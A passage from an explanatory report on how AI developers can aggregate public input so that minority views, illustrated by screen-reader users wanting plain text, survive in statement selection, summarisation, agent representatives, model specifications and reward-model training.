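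A single request to the same model for five representative statements did nearly as well, with 78. The researchers also looked for groups whose members would all have been better represented by the same statement from the other list. Here the more elaborate process had a clearer advantage. The largest such group had five people for its list and nine for the simple one, both well below the quota of 20. The five wanted to criminalise abortion in all cases, and proportionality does not entitle a group that small to a statement on a list of five.

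A real model makes mistakes, and Boehmer and colleagues calculate how much these mistakes weaken the guarantee. If the model's statements have only 80 per cent as many supporters as the best possible ones, a group has to be 1/0.8 = 1.25 times as large to be sure of representation. In the example, that means 125 people instead of 100, so C would no longer be protected.

Boehmer and colleagues also replace the fixed number of statements with a word limit. In one test, 80 people shared 160 words, or two words each, so a 20-word statement needed ten supporters. Across three sets of drug reviews and one Polis discussion about a city in Kentucky, 5 to 19 per cent of the alternative statements they sampled showed that their method violated the guarantee, compared with 13 to 68 per cent for the four simpler methods they tried. However, GPT-4o judged how well the statements represented people, and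 nobody asked the people themselves.

For important decisions, Fish and colleagues suggest that participants check the model's list by voting on it alongside statements that other participants have written. The organisers would adopt the list only if none of those statements exposed a violation. C could then submit S4 in its own words and show with real votes that the model had overlooked it.

### Blocking a single text

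Sometimes there is only one place to fill, such as the paragraph on how a model should discuss abortion. The quota is then n/1, which is all the participants, so justified representation protects no minority. In 1981 the economist Hervé Moulin proposed a different guarantee for such choices. A group can block a draft if its members all prefer enough of the other drafts to it, and smaller groups must prefer more of them. A group with 30 per cent of the participants must prefer more than 70 per cent of the drafts, and a group with 10 per cent must prefer more than 90 per cent. The proportional veto core consists of the drafts that no group can block.

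Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) argue in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* that this defines common ground better than winning a majority vote does. They criticise the Habermas Machine for choosing among its drafts with the Schulze rule, a majority method that can override a minority to satisfy a slightly larger group.

C's power to block depends on the number of drafts. With ten, it cannot block any, because its members can prefer at most nine others to the one they dislike, which is exactly 90 per cent, and blocking requires more than that. With 20, C can block the draft that all its members rank last, because they prefer the other 19, or 95 per cent. With 100, it can block nine, provided its members agree on the 91 they prefer. As with bridging, C can block drafts but cannot secure the one it wants, though here nobody has to identify C as a group.

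#### Where the drafts come from

The mix of drafts matters as much as their number, so whoever supplies the drafts can weaken a minority's veto without changing any votes. Suppose C's members prefer every draft that mentions screen readers to every draft that omits them. If 5 per cent of the drafts omit screen readers, C can block all of those drafts, because it prefers the other 95 per cent. If 30 per cent omit them, C prefers only 70 per cent to all of those drafts, and can block at most the ones it likes least.

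Chooi and colleagues defend this dependence with the example of a language model that writes 99 neutral summaries and one that insults a minority. Any group with more than 1 per cent of the participants can block the insult if it prefers the neutral versions. The Schulze rule would count the neutral summaries as one option if voters saw them as interchangeable, so the insult would win if a slight majority preferred it. This defence assumes that insults are rare among the drafts because they are rare in the population. To make the drafts reflect the population, the researchers suggest picking participants at random and having a model write a draft from each one's point of view. About a tenth of the drafts would then be written from C's perspective.

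Once the drafts exist, the organisers pick a participant at random to strike out their least favourite remaining draft, and repeat this until one draft is left. With 20 drafts, 19 people get a veto, and there is a 13.5 per cent chance (0.9¹⁹) that none of them belongs to C. The mathematical guarantee needs far more drafts. By the formula in Chooi and colleagues' proof, the organisers would need about 48,000 to be 95 per cent sure of a result within five percentage points of the exact veto core.

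Far fewer were enough in their simulations. For each of six political topics, GPT-5 mini played 100 voters with different backgrounds, wrote a statement for each and ranked the statements as each voter would. The selection methods saw only 20 voters and 20 statements. The researchers then measured how easily a group in the full population could block the winner. They added the group's share of voters to the share of statements it preferred, and counted anything above 100 per cent as excess. A score of zero means that no group could block the statement. For abortion, the average excess was:

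| Method | Mixed voters | Conservative voters |
|---|---|---|
| Veto rule | 0.1 points | 0.1 points |
| Random statement | 6.1 | 17.5 |
| New statement by a model that knows only the topic | 1.0 | 27.8 |
| New statement by a model that also has descriptions of 20 voters | 0.3 | 10.7 |

The language model was good at finding common ground among voters in general but poor at finding it among conservatives, even when given descriptions of them. A developer that asks a model to write a compromise for an unusual community could have the same problem. Among the mixed voters, the Schulze rule averaged 1.1 points, while choosing the statement with the most first preferences averaged 8.7, which was worse than picking at random. All the voters were simulated, so the results show how the methods handle a given set of rankings, not whether real people would accept the winning text.

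### Which rules represent the most people

Hafid and colleagues ran the broadest comparison on real opinions, using six questions from the Remesh discussions about protest, each with 105 to 307 participants and about as many written opinions. For each question, they chose lists of different lengths by counting approvals, bridging, maximising diversity and applying approximate versions of the representation guarantees. They also designed their own rule, DiverseBJR, which adds a preference for varied opinions to the balanced guarantee. As a baseline, they made 100 random selections.

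They measured five things: how many people approved of nothing on the list, the same figure for the median political group, whether any chosen opinion had support across all political groups, how well the list covered the range of opinions, and how much it repeated itself. On four of the questions, almost any list did well, because five random opinions left fewer than 5 per cent of people without one they approved of. The other two, on which random selection left out more than 20 per cent, were a harder test:

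| Rule | People represented on the two controversial questions | Other results |
|---|---|---|
| Counting approvals | About as many as random selection, or fewer | Usually the worst coverage of the range of opinions |
| Bridging | More than counting approvals, usually fewer than the representation rules | The most agreement across political groups |
| Diversity | Sometimes more than the two standard representation rules on lists of moderate length | The best coverage and least repetition |
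| Justified and balanced representation | Among the most on short lists | About as much cross-group agreement as counting approvals |
| DiverseBJR | Usually the most on lists of two or three | Little repetition on short lists |

Counting approvals did badly because popular opinions tend to resemble one another. Once the first opinion chosen has satisfied a large group, the second and third mostly satisfy the same people. The representation rules set those people aside and select an opinion that the others share. But no rule did best on every measure, so a developer has to decide whether to prioritise including everyone, finding agreement or showing the full range of views.

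To check that these results did not come from Remesh's predicted votes, Hafid and colleagues repeated the test on complete votes from 174 five-person groups in a British online assembly. They left out bridging because it needs data on political leanings, which the public dataset lacks. The pattern was similar, except that counting approvals did best when the list had only one opinion. That is expected because the most approved opinion, by definition, leaves out the fewest people. The representation rules, as the researchers programmed them, choose a single opinion at random unless everybody approves of one.

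The measure of representation is also lenient, because a person counts as represented if they approve of one opinion on the list, however mildly. By this measure, 70 members of C would count as represented by S1 alone. The evidence on controversial questions comes from only two questions on one subject. Hafid and colleagues reanalysed old votes, so no participant saw the lists or said whether they felt represented by them. A developer could find out by showing participants the finished list and asking, as Fish and colleagues did, how well it captures their view.

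## Using a language model to merge or represent people's views

Many consultations collect free-text comments, and somebody has to condense them into a usable document. At 250 words a minute, reading 1,000 65-word comments takes more than four hours, and reading 10,000 takes about 43 hours. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, point out that language models can replace the trained staff who would otherwise read, sort and summarise the comments. The cost of running a model of a given quality has fallen roughly tenfold a year.

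Unlike a vote, a summary usually has no counting rule that anybody can inspect. Suppose a model condenses comments from the 1,000-person example into 300 words. If space were divided exactly by number of people, the 100 screen-reader users in group C would get 30 words, enough to ask for a plain-text version of every answer. A view held by ten people would get three words, too few to express it. The model has to give that view more than its share or leave it out, and usually nobody has specified which.

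### How the Habermas Machine works

Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine is the best-tested system for merging opinions into one text. It works as follows:

1. Each member of a group of about five privately writes a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model drafts 16 possible group statements.
3. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, based on that member's written opinion.
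4. The Schulze rule, a majority voting method, combines the predicted rankings and picks a draft. The system repeats this process until it has four finalists.
5. The members rank the finalists themselves, and the Schulze rule picks the winner.
6. Each member privately criticises the winner. The system uses the criticisms to write new drafts, and the members rank those too.

The cycle could continue, but the experiments stopped after one round of criticism. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) tested the system on 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. In one experiment, 439 people formed 75 groups, and one member of each group acted as mediator and could earn a bonus for writing statements the others liked. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the mediator's 56 per cent of the time. The main experiments covered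 1,047 discussions among 1,692 people, who preferred the revised statement to the first one about two-thirds of the time.

### How much weight minorities received

To measure minority influence, Tessler and colleagues used a program that turns a text into a list of 768 numbers, called an embedding. Texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. For each question, the researchers drew a line between the embeddings for agreement and disagreement, and measured where every opinion and group statement fell on it. They used regression to find the mixture of majority and minority opinions that best matched the group statement's position.

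Minorities made up 29 per cent of group members on average. Their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones. If the majority sits at +1 and the minority at −1, the first statement is at 0.71 − 0.29 = 0.42 and the revised one is at 0.64 − 0.36 = 0.28, which is closer to the middle but still on the majority's side. Nobody chose 0.36 as the right weight. The researchers think the increase occurred because the first statement appealed to the majority, the minority criticised it, and the system then responded to that criticism.

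This measures only how far a text leans for or against a proposal. A statement about answer formats could move towards C's side without mentioning plain text. Outside raters also saw no clear difference in whether the machine's and the human mediators' statements included the minority view, and thought the machine's statements captured the majority view better.

The small groups also limit the finding. A minority in a group of five is one or two people, or 20 to 40 per cent, so the experiments provide little evidence about a view held by 1 per cent of participants in a large consultation.

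Extra weight in the text also did not mean that minorities won more people over. The majority grew in 29 to 32 per cent of discussions and the minority in 20 to 26 per cent.

### Amplifying minorities on purpose

Chooi and colleagues object that the result about minority influence holds only on average. If minorities had a weight of 0.58 in half the groups and zero in the others, the average would still be 0.29. The Schulze rule does not guarantee a minority any influence in a particular group.

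A different aggregation rule could amplify minority voices on purpose. In their 2026 follow-up, Tessler and colleagues describe a predecessor of the Habermas Machine that tried several, ranging from treating everyone's predicted satisfaction equally to considering only the least satisfied person. An invented group with three members in the majority and two in the minority shows how much the choice matters. The numbers are predicted ratings out of 10:

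| Draft | Each majority member | Each minority member | Total | Lowest rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 9 | 2 | 31 | 2 |
| Y | 8 | 5 | 34 | 5 |
| Z | 6 | 7 | 32 | 6 |

The Schulze rule picks X because three of the five members rank it first. Y has the highest total, and Z has the highest minimum.

Giving the two minority members extra votes under the Schulze rule doesn't produce a compromise. If each of their ballots counts as 1.5 votes, the two sides tie at three votes. At any higher weight, the minority gets its favourite, Z, and the majority has no more influence than the minority had before. The proportional veto core contains only the compromise, Y, because each side can block the other's favourite. A developer that wants one text to accommodate a minority should therefore consider changing the voting rule before it considers weighting the ballots.

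However, a voting rule can only choose among the drafts it is given. The original system prevented exact duplicates but did nothing else to make the drafts diverse. If each draft independently has a 10 per cent chance of including C's request, there is a 19 per cent chance (0.9¹⁶) that all 16 omit it.

The rule also depends on predictions of what people want. Tessler and colleagues warn that these predictions may be less accurate for people who write in non-standard English or struggle to express their views. If the model misunderstands such a person, giving their predicted ranking more weight amplifies the mistake.

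*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) describes Volpe's argument that optimising for consensus may conflict with deliberation, which the paper traces to Habermas's own theory. The designers reply that a group statement can include a range of opinions, and that people may endorse it as a fair account of a disagreement. A developer writing a model specification would still have to settle that disagreement.

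Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg suggest that people may also trust the system because they misunderstand design choices such as the ranking method, in a response described in MINT Research's *Letter in Science (2025): 'AI Mediators May Change Deliberative Outcomes'*. Organisers could show participants a case like the table above and ask which draft they think should win.

### What happens in larger summaries

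Summaries of hundreds of comments seem to represent minorities less well. In *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*, Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected 3,000 opinions from Americans, 300 on each of ten questions. Another 4,500 people wrote their own opinions and rated model-written summaries on measures including how well each reflected their perspective. The researchers trained a small model to predict these ratings and used it to evaluate summaries by 18 language models.

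To study minorities more closely, the researchers gathered 1,000 new opinions on tariffs and 1,000 on how AI had changed people's lives. They asked participants whether their opinion differed from that of most Americans, and treated those who answered yes as the minority. Every model represented these people less well than the other participants. On a scale from 0 to 1, the gap reached 0.08 for tariffs and about 0.02 for AI.

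The researchers also used embeddings to find unusual opinions on the original ten questions. The average gap was 0.036, compared with 0.001 for randomly chosen groups of the same size. Given how they converted the ratings, 0.036 is about 0.3 points on the five-point scale that people used, and 0.08 is about 0.6 points. The average gap is modest, but it appeared in all the models.

However, the trained model's predictions correlate at only about 0.5 with people's ratings of how well a summary represents them. If the model is worse at recognising unusual opinions, that may explain part of the gap. A comment can also have an unusual embedding because it is vague or off topic, and a good summary might leave such a comment out.

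These results don't necessarily contradict those from the Habermas Machine, because the two studies measure different things. In the earlier calculation, the first group statement weighted the minority exactly in proportion to its share, but was 1.42 away from the minority's position and 0.58 from the majority's. A text can therefore weight opinions in proportion and still represent the minority less well. A summary can avoid this by describing each position separately, which is harder in a statement that everyone has to endorse.

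#### The order of the comments

Zhu and colleagues asked two models to summarise the first 500 comments and then all 1,000 on each of the two extra topics. A comment's position made no consistent difference to how well the summaries represented it, so the test doesn't support the warning in their abstract that the order of the comments can bias a summary.

Order did matter in *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (2025), which examined summaries of debates. All the models showed a strong positional bias, and all except GPT-5 favoured people who spoke early or late over those in the middle. Changing the prompt had no significant effect. The results may differ because speeches in a debate respond to one another, while most survey comments do not. In any case, organisers can easily shuffle comments.

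#### Merging in stages

Tessler and colleagues suggest that a large consultation could merge opinions in stages, so that people can check each step. A thousand participants would form 100 tables of ten. The system would write a statement for each table, merge the tables into ten clusters, and then merge the clusters.

How organisers seat a minority could then determine whether its request survives. Suppose, for simplicity, that each merge keeps a point only if at least two of its ten inputs make it:

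| Where C's 100 members sit | Tables that keep the request | Clusters that keep it | In the final text? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One at each of the 100 tables | 0 | 0 | No |
| Two at each of 50 tables, with five of those tables in every cluster | 50 | 10 | Yes |
| Ten at each of 10 tables, all in one cluster | 10 | 1 | No |

The same number of people make the request in every row. A real model wouldn't apply such a strict threshold, but organisers should still check whether different seating plans lead to different texts. They could also carry a list of omitted requests through every stage, so that these can be reconsidered in the final merge.

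### Models that stand in for participants

A language model can also argue or vote on behalf of someone who isn't there. This would let people contribute to far more discussions than they have time for, but a model that represents people poorly could leave out unusual views while appearing to include everyone.

Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, tested such representatives with 746 Americans. The task was to divide a budget between four AI safety priorities. Each person tried three processes in random order, and rated their satisfaction from 1 to 10:

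| Process | Average rating |
|---|---|
| The person discusses the budget with four AI agents | 7.6 |
| An agent interviews the person, then joins the discussion on their behalf | 6.9 |
| A single model interviews the person and writes the budget | 6.1 |

The representatives closed 53 per cent of the gap between the lowest and highest ratings, and 68 per cent on a longer satisfaction questionnaire. Participants considered using representatives about as fair as taking part directly. But nobody discussed the budget with other human participants, so the experiment doesn't show how representatives compare with an ordinary deliberation.

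Some agents are much more influential than others when they represent people. Anthis and colleagues ran 5,947 budget discussions between agents representing simulated people. Agents moved the final budget closer to their person's preferences when instructed to write longer messages, cooperate less or ask for specific numbers. They also had more influence when they spoke later or ran on Claude Opus 5. Agents running on Mistral Large had the least influence.

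A blind participant who asks for a brief, polite AI representative could lose influence to someone who asks for a stubborn, long-winded one. Organisers can reduce this advantage by using the same model for everyone, setting equal word limits and randomising the speaking order. They would still have to decide whether people may tell their representatives not to compromise.

Agents may also agree too easily. In another 1,000 simulated discussions, they wrote policies in ordinary language instead of dividing a budget. Every discussion ended at the earliest possible round because the agents had already agreed. The researchers switched to budgets partly to create real disagreement. Quick agreement is a warning sign if the agents are supposed to represent people with different values.

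#### Agents that sound alike

The public platform Habermolt has a similar problem. Its agents interview users, store what they learn, and join later discussions while the users are away. In *Habermolt*, Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) measured how similar the agents' opinions were within each discussion, on a scale where identical embeddings score 1. Opinions that agents wrote from stored information were more alike, averaging 0.745, compared with 0.649 when the agent had first interviewed the user about the topic. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions written from stored information started with the same four words.

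Only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, so the size of the difference is uncertain. But agents with longer user profiles didn't write more distinctive opinions, and agents from outside the platform were just as similar to one another. So asking people about the specific topic seems more useful than collecting more background information about them.

Habermolt also puts late proposals at a disadvantage. When an agent adds a new statement, the platform places it in the middle of every earlier agent's ranking until that agent reconsiders. Low and colleagues found only one ranking per agent in each discussion, which suggests that agents didn't reconsider. A new idea that everyone would have ranked highly could therefore stay in the middle of most rankings.

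#### Predicting unusual views

A high average accuracy doesn't show that a model can represent people with unusual views. In *Agora* (Ravi, Gokhale and colleagues, 2026), an AI interviewer spoke to 90 people about the minimum wage and about hiring domestic or foreign workers. A language model then used the transcripts to predict the interviewees' positions on two policies, with an average accuracy of 82 per cent. The interviews covered the same subjects as the policies, so the task was easier than predicting someone's opinion on a new issue.

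A model can have high overall accuracy and still be wrong about most people in the minority. Suppose 90 per cent of people hold the majority view. A model that is right about 90 per cent of them but only 10 per cent of the minority has an overall accuracy of 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82 per cent. Predicting the majority view for everybody would raise its accuracy to 90 per cent but make it wrong about everyone in the minority. Ravi and colleagues report only the average, so their result doesn't show how often the model was wrong about the minority. Before using representatives in a consultation, organisers should measure accuracy separately for people who disagree with the majority.

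### Checks an organiser can run

The most direct check is to show the text to people with minority views and ask whether it states their position. Organisers can reuse Zhu and colleagues' question about how well a summary reflects the reader's perspective, then compare C's average answer with everyone else's. If all 1,000 participants answer and the ratings have a standard deviation of one point, a real gap of 0.3 points would be statistically significant about four times in five. If only ten people hold a view, it makes more sense to ask all ten what is missing.

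Organisers can also run the summariser 20 times with the comments in a different order each time. If C's request appears in only eight of the summaries, whether the published one includes it depends largely on chance. They can then remove C's comments and run the summariser again. If the summaries don't change, those comments had no influence.

Someone should read the most unusual comments in full. Embeddings can help find them, as they did for Zhu and colleagues. Reading fifty 65-word comments takes about 13 minutes, which is manageable even when reading all 1,000 is not. The reader can discard spam, send misunderstood comments back to the summariser, and put new proposals to a vote.

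Tessler and colleagues suggest that systems that predict people's rankings should show participants the predictions so that they can correct them. The system could also ask for more information when its predictions about what someone wants are uncertain. Organisers should record how often each group makes corrections, because frequent corrections from group C would suggest that the model predicts its members' rankings less accurately.

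Organisers shouldn't treat a user's silence as approval. Of 91 Habermolt users whose agents had submitted opinions, only eight ever revised one, even though the platform sends weekly emails asking users to review their agent's actions. Organisers need to ask a random sample of users, with extra people from small groups, whether their agent represented them correctly. Low and colleagues recommend distinguishing between users whose agent made a mistake and users who have changed their minds. If the agent made a mistake, organisers should check its earlier contributions, because correcting a user's profile on Habermolt affects only future contributions.

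## Writing minority views into model behaviour

Once organisers have selected a statement, the developer still has to turn it into behaviour. A minority view can become:

- a default, which applies to everyone who doesn't ask for something else
- an exception, which applies only to the people affected
- a setting, which each user can switch on
- a duty to present several views when a question is contested
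- a recorded dissent, which changes nothing for now but goes back to participants at the next revision

### Plain text for the people who need it

In the 1,000-person example, S4 asks for a plain-text version of every answer, and S5 asks for images and rich layout by default. The earlier calculation about stakes gave each person a score from 0 to 100 for how well the chatbot serves them. With the same scores, an exception does much better than either rule alone:

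| Rule | Each member of A and B | Each member of C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rich layout for everyone | 100 | 0 | 90.0 |
| Plain text for everyone | 81 | 100 | 82.9 |
| Rich layout, but plain text on request | 100 | 95 | 99.5 |

The 95 allows for the effort of asking. Groups A and B lose nothing, and the screen-reader users in group C get almost everything they wanted from S4, provided they know they can ask. If 40 of the 100 never find out, the average is still 95.7, but those 40 are no better off than under S5.

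The wording of the default affects how many people the exception applies to. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) distinguishes "user" defaults, which change only when somebody explicitly asks, from "guidelines", which can also be overridden by context. For example, a request to talk like a pirate is enough to lift the guideline against swearing. If S5 were a guideline, a passing mention of a screen reader could be enough to switch the model to plain text.

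The model will sometimes choose the wrong format. Someone in A or B loses 19 points when sent plain text, while someone in C loses 100 when sent rich layout. On these numbers, the model should switch to plain text whenever the chance that the user needs it exceeds 19/119, or about one in six. It should also remember which format a user needs. Otherwise, someone who starts five conversations a day would have to ask about 1,800 times a year.

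### When an exception affects somebody else

An exception for plain text works because the format affects only the person who receives it. A parent could not reasonably have a setting that makes the model say vaccines cause autism, because the child would bear the risk. A setting that lets the model mock a religion has the same problem if the user posts the results.

Political persuasion is harder, because the person affected may seem to have agreed to it. In one example in OpenAI's Spec, a 41-year-old father says he plans to vote for Candidate X and asks the model to change his mind. The model should give him general arguments for the other candidate but not tailor them to him. If it tailored them, anyone could get material for manipulating a particular man by pretending to be him. An exception for people who consent would also cover people who lie about who they are, so the developer needs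 one rule for everybody.

On moral disputes, the model can sometimes describe the disagreement without settling it. If a user asks whether euthanasia should be legal, the model should by default explain the relevant laws, norms and cultural perspectives without taking a side. More generally, OpenAI wants it to present the strongest arguments for each significant view, and to give each view space in proportion to how widely it is accepted and how well the evidence supports it.

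That keeps a minority view from disappearing, but the view may still get very little space. In 1958, when 4 per cent of Americans approved of marriage between Black and White people, a 500-word answer divided in proportion to acceptance alone would have given their view 20 words. OpenAI makes an exception for fundamental human rights, so the model should say plainly that slavery is wrong. However, somebody first has to recognise that a right is at stake, which most Americans in 1958 did not. Giving each significant view at least one complete argument would be safer than strict proportionality.

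A model required to present several views still needs a rule for when it has to act. It can describe both sides of the debate about assisted death, but when a particular person asks for help planning one, it must either help or decline. Once the developer chooses a rule, it can only record the losing side's dissent. To be useful, the record should include who supported the rejected rule, why the developer rejected it and what would justify reopening the question.

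### Which proposals OpenAI adopted

After its 2025 consultation, OpenAI adopted a rule, refused an exception and postponed a setting. Participants and the model applying the Spec agreed about 80 per cent of the time overall, and OpenAI found high agreement on honesty, fairness and objectivity. The largest gaps concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The overall figure doesn't show how often minorities agreed with the model. It would be 80 per cent even if nine-tenths of participants agreed with the model 85 per cent of the time and the rest only 35 per cent.

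OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a consultancy's summary of the study, lists what happened to three of the proposals:

| Proposal | Decision | Position in the October 2025 Spec |
|---|---|---|
| Make clear that persuasive political content for a broad audience is allowed, whatever the topic, politician or party | Adopted | Allowed |
| Allow more political content tailored to particular people or groups | Not adopted | Forbidden by a rule that no user or developer can override |
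| Allow erotica for consenting adults | Deferred | Forbidden outside contexts such as art and science |

The adopted change clarified that the existing permission for general persuasive content includes content about a specific candidate. The two proposals for larger changes were not adopted, although many participants supported each of them. The review therefore limited the influence of popular views as well as rare ones.

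OpenAI had a reasonable argument on tailored persuasion. Participants judged one conversation at a time, so they had no reason to think about what would happen if a campaign sent a million different messages to a million voters. Reviewers did consider this, and that kind of effect on other people rules out an exception.

Erotica looks more like plain text, since adults who don't want it can leave it off. But the developer has to know who is an adult, and a wrong guess matters much more here. If exposing a child is 200 times as bad as refusing an adult, the model would have to be about 99.5 per cent sure that the user is an adult before writing erotica. The Spec lets OpenAI vary this rule by age, and the company had been exploring a "grown-up mode" since users asked for one in 2024.

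OpenAI still hasn't released that setting. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced an adult mode in October 2025. The company delayed it twice and then shelved it indefinitely after objections from staff, advisers and investors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). It still had no launch date in September 2026, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026). Participants who heard in 2025 that their proposal was only deferred have so far got the same result as if OpenAI had refused it.

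Two other passages in the October 2025 Spec probably came from the consultation. One tells the model to respond supportively when someone seems to be at risk of suicide but doesn't say so, for example when a user who has lost their job and can't pay the rent asks where to buy rope. OpenAI says that a researcher reading the responses inferred that participants would value attention to indirect signs like this, and that the automated method missed this preference. The other passage makes clear that the model may criticise conversion therapy, which fits the gap on pseudoscience. If finding a rare concern takes this kind of inference, somebody needs to read the comments as well as measure agreement.

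OpenAI did not show participants the final proposals. A reasoning model checked whether participants' written explanations supported the intention behind each edit that a researcher drafted. This check can catch an edit that plainly contradicts the comments, but someone who wants the model to notice indirect signs of suicide may still dislike the answer OpenAI wrote. The company acknowledges that it would have to ask people about the proposed change and its effects to know whether they support it.

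It also suggests that future work could define several defaults that reflect different perspectives. The developer would then have to decide who gets which one. Participants in the 2025 forum on AI agents wanted agents to ask about their culture instead of guessing it, so they would presumably want to choose their own default.

### What CoVal does with conflicting criteria

OpenAI's CoVal dataset records disagreement much more fully than the Spec does, with about 15,000 criteria for 986 requests. The full version includes criteria that contradict each other, while the core version keeps only compatible ones.

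One request comes from a manager who thinks women are too emotional to lead and wants to avoid hiring them without getting sued. The full version includes one criterion to state a clear moral objection and another to stay neutral and not scold, both with positive average ratings. The core version omits both but keeps a warning about legal penalties, a challenge to the stereotype, the business case for women leaders and a refusal to encourage men-only job advertisements. This removed the conflict by leaving out the question of whether to object on moral grounds, as happened with the two opposed statements about liberty and the common good in Anthropic's experiment.

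The full version averages the ratings for each criterion, which can also hide conflict. If eight people rate a criterion 10 and eight rate it −10, the average is zero, the same as if nobody cared. Or suppose 18 people rate "use images" 3 because they find pictures pleasant, and two screen-reader users rate it −10. The average is (54 − 20)/20 = 1.7, so an answer gains points for using images.

Hitzig and colleagues tested whether the scores predict which new answers people prefer. With both the full and core versions, people preferred the higher-scoring answer in a little over 60 per cent of individual comparisons. The full version ordered 75 per cent of pairs the same way as the crowd's overall ranking, and the core version 76 per cent.

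Removing the conflicting criteria therefore made no visible difference to how well the scores predicted the crowd's preferences. That helps anyone who wants a short list, but it also means this test can't show whether a minority has lost something important. Hitzig and colleagues suggest reporting results under different weightings or for separate subgroups when people disagree. Because the full dataset is public, outsiders can do this too.

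### The model trained on the public's rules

In Anthropic's 2023 experiment, Huang and colleagues found that the model trained on the public's rules did as well as the one trained on Anthropic's own constitution on tests of language, mathematics, helpfulness and harmlessness. The public's model showed less bias on all nine social dimensions of BBQ, a test of whether a model relies on stereotypes when a question doesn't give enough information to answer it. On contentious topics, it tended to reframe the issue positively where the other model refused.

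Using the public's rules did not measurably reduce the model's ability and had some benefit for groups that people stereotype. The result is weaker evidence about whether any particular rule worked, because the researchers had no direct measure of how closely a model followed its constitution. BBQ tests for stereotypes about disability, but a model can avoid stereotypes about blind people and still send them a table that their software can't read.

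Huang and colleagues also considered keeping every statement and using each one's cross-group score to decide how often it guided training. In the example, with C merged into B, S5 would guide 33 per cent of the comparisons and S4 9 per cent. S4 would then stay in the constitution instead of falling below a cutoff, but it could still have almost no influence on the finished model because of how training combines conflicting judgments.

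### How training averages disagreement away

Developers commonly train a chatbot with a reward model, a second model that gives each answer a single score. They collect people's choices between pairs of answers, fit the scores to those choices, and then train the chatbot to write answers that score highly. The usual formula says that the probability of someone preferring answer x to answer y is:

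P(x preferred to y) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(x) − r(y)))

Here r(x) and r(y) are the scores of the two answers. Suppose everyone in A and B chooses the rich layout and everyone in C chooses plain text, so 90 per cent of the choices favour the rich layout. The best-fitting difference between the scores is ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2. It would be the same if all 1,000 people mildly preferred the rich layout and chose it nine times in ten. Once the developer has pooled the choices, the reward model can't distinguish a minority that needs something else from a population that is slightly undecided.

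The next step, training the chatbot to score highly, can reduce the minority's influence further. A chatbot that simply maximises its score will always use the rich layout, even though only 90 per cent of the choices favoured it. Developers usually soften this effect by penalising the chatbot for moving too far from its original behaviour. If it originally used each format half the time, the odds of rich layout after training are 9 to the power 1/β, where β is the strength of the penalty. The chatbot then uses rich layout 90 per cent of the time with β = 1 and 98.8 per cent of the time with β = 0.5. With β = 0.1, it produces plain text about once in 3.5 billion answers.

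The simplest remedy is to give the reward model information about who is asking. If the training data include requests that mention a screen reader, and C's members judge the answers, the reward model can learn to score plain text higher for those requests and rich layout higher for the rest. This builds the same exception into the training data. It doesn't work when everybody has to get the same answer.

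### Training for the worst-off group

MaxMin-RLHF, which Souradip Chakraborty and colleagues proposed in 2024, trains a chatbot to raise the score of whichever group is doing worst, rather than the average score. Before that training, it sorts people into groups by their choices and fits a separate reward model to each group, repeating both steps until the groups stop changing.

Suppose the chatbot can't tell who is reading, but could also send both formats in one answer, which makes it longer. The scores for the first two formats are the same as before:

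| Answer | A and B | C | Average of all 1,000 | Worst-off group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rich layout | 100 | 0 | 90.0 | 0 |
| Plain text | 81 | 100 | 82.9 | 81 |
| Both formats | 88 | 90 | 88.2 | 88 |

Ordinary training picks the rich layout because it has the highest average. MaxMin picks both formats. Each member of the majority loses 12 points, each member of C gains 90, and the average falls by only 1.8. The setting in the first table is still better, at 99.5, so a developer should use MaxMin only when the answer can't vary by user.

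Chakraborty and colleagues reported that their method improved the minority's win rate by over 33 per cent compared with ordinary training, without making the majority worse off. The win rate is how often a group's reward model prefers the new answers to those of a comparison model. This result does not mean that a compromise will always leave the majority as well off as before. In the table, every format that helps C makes A and B worse off.

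The method can also give far too much power to a tiny group. Suppose five participants want every answer in rhyme. They score rhyme at 90 and everything else at 10, while everyone else scores rhyme at 20. The lowest group score is then 0 for the rich layout, 10 for plain text or both formats, and 20 for rhyme, so MaxMin chooses rhyme, which 900 people score 80 points lower than the rich layout. A minimum group size would prevent this, but the developer would have to set it in advance and keep it low enough to include C. The developer would also have to check that a score of 10 means something similar in different groups.

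#### Reproducing the spread of opinion

Another approach is to train a model so that its answers vary as much as people's opinions do. If 10 per cent of participants prefer plain text, the model uses it 10 per cent of the time. This is useful for predicting survey results, but not for serving the people who took part. C's members would get a readable answer only one time in ten, which is still better for them than always getting the rich layout, and A and B would get plain text just as often for no reason.

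For contested questions, it makes more sense to put the variety inside each answer, so that every user sees the main positions. The model must also have learned those positions. In 2025, Lily Hong Zhang, Smitha Milli and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and found that their preferences varied much more than the answers of 21 leading language models. If people compare answers that are all alike, their choices can't show what they disagree about. Zhang and colleagues found that prompting a model to write deliberately different answers made it much easier for training methods to learn diverse preferences.

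OpenAI did something similar in its consultation. For each request, a model wrote three answers reflecting different realistic opinions, and GPT-4o added a fourth. That helps only if the model can produce the minority's opinion. For S4, at least one answer would have to be in plain text, and the people comparing the answers would have to include a member of C.

#### Testing the finished model

After training, the developer should test the exception separately. In March 2026, OpenAI released a set of test scenarios that covers as many parts of its Spec as possible with a small number of examples. Such a test is good for spotting broad problems but can easily miss a rule that matters to few people. If only one scenario in a 500-scenario test involved a screen reader, a model that always ignored the request for plain text could still score 99.8 per cent. The developer could collect a hundred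 requests written by screen-reader users, covering recipes, tables, code and medical advice, and measure how often the model gives them an answer they can use.

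## Protecting the process from organised and fake participants

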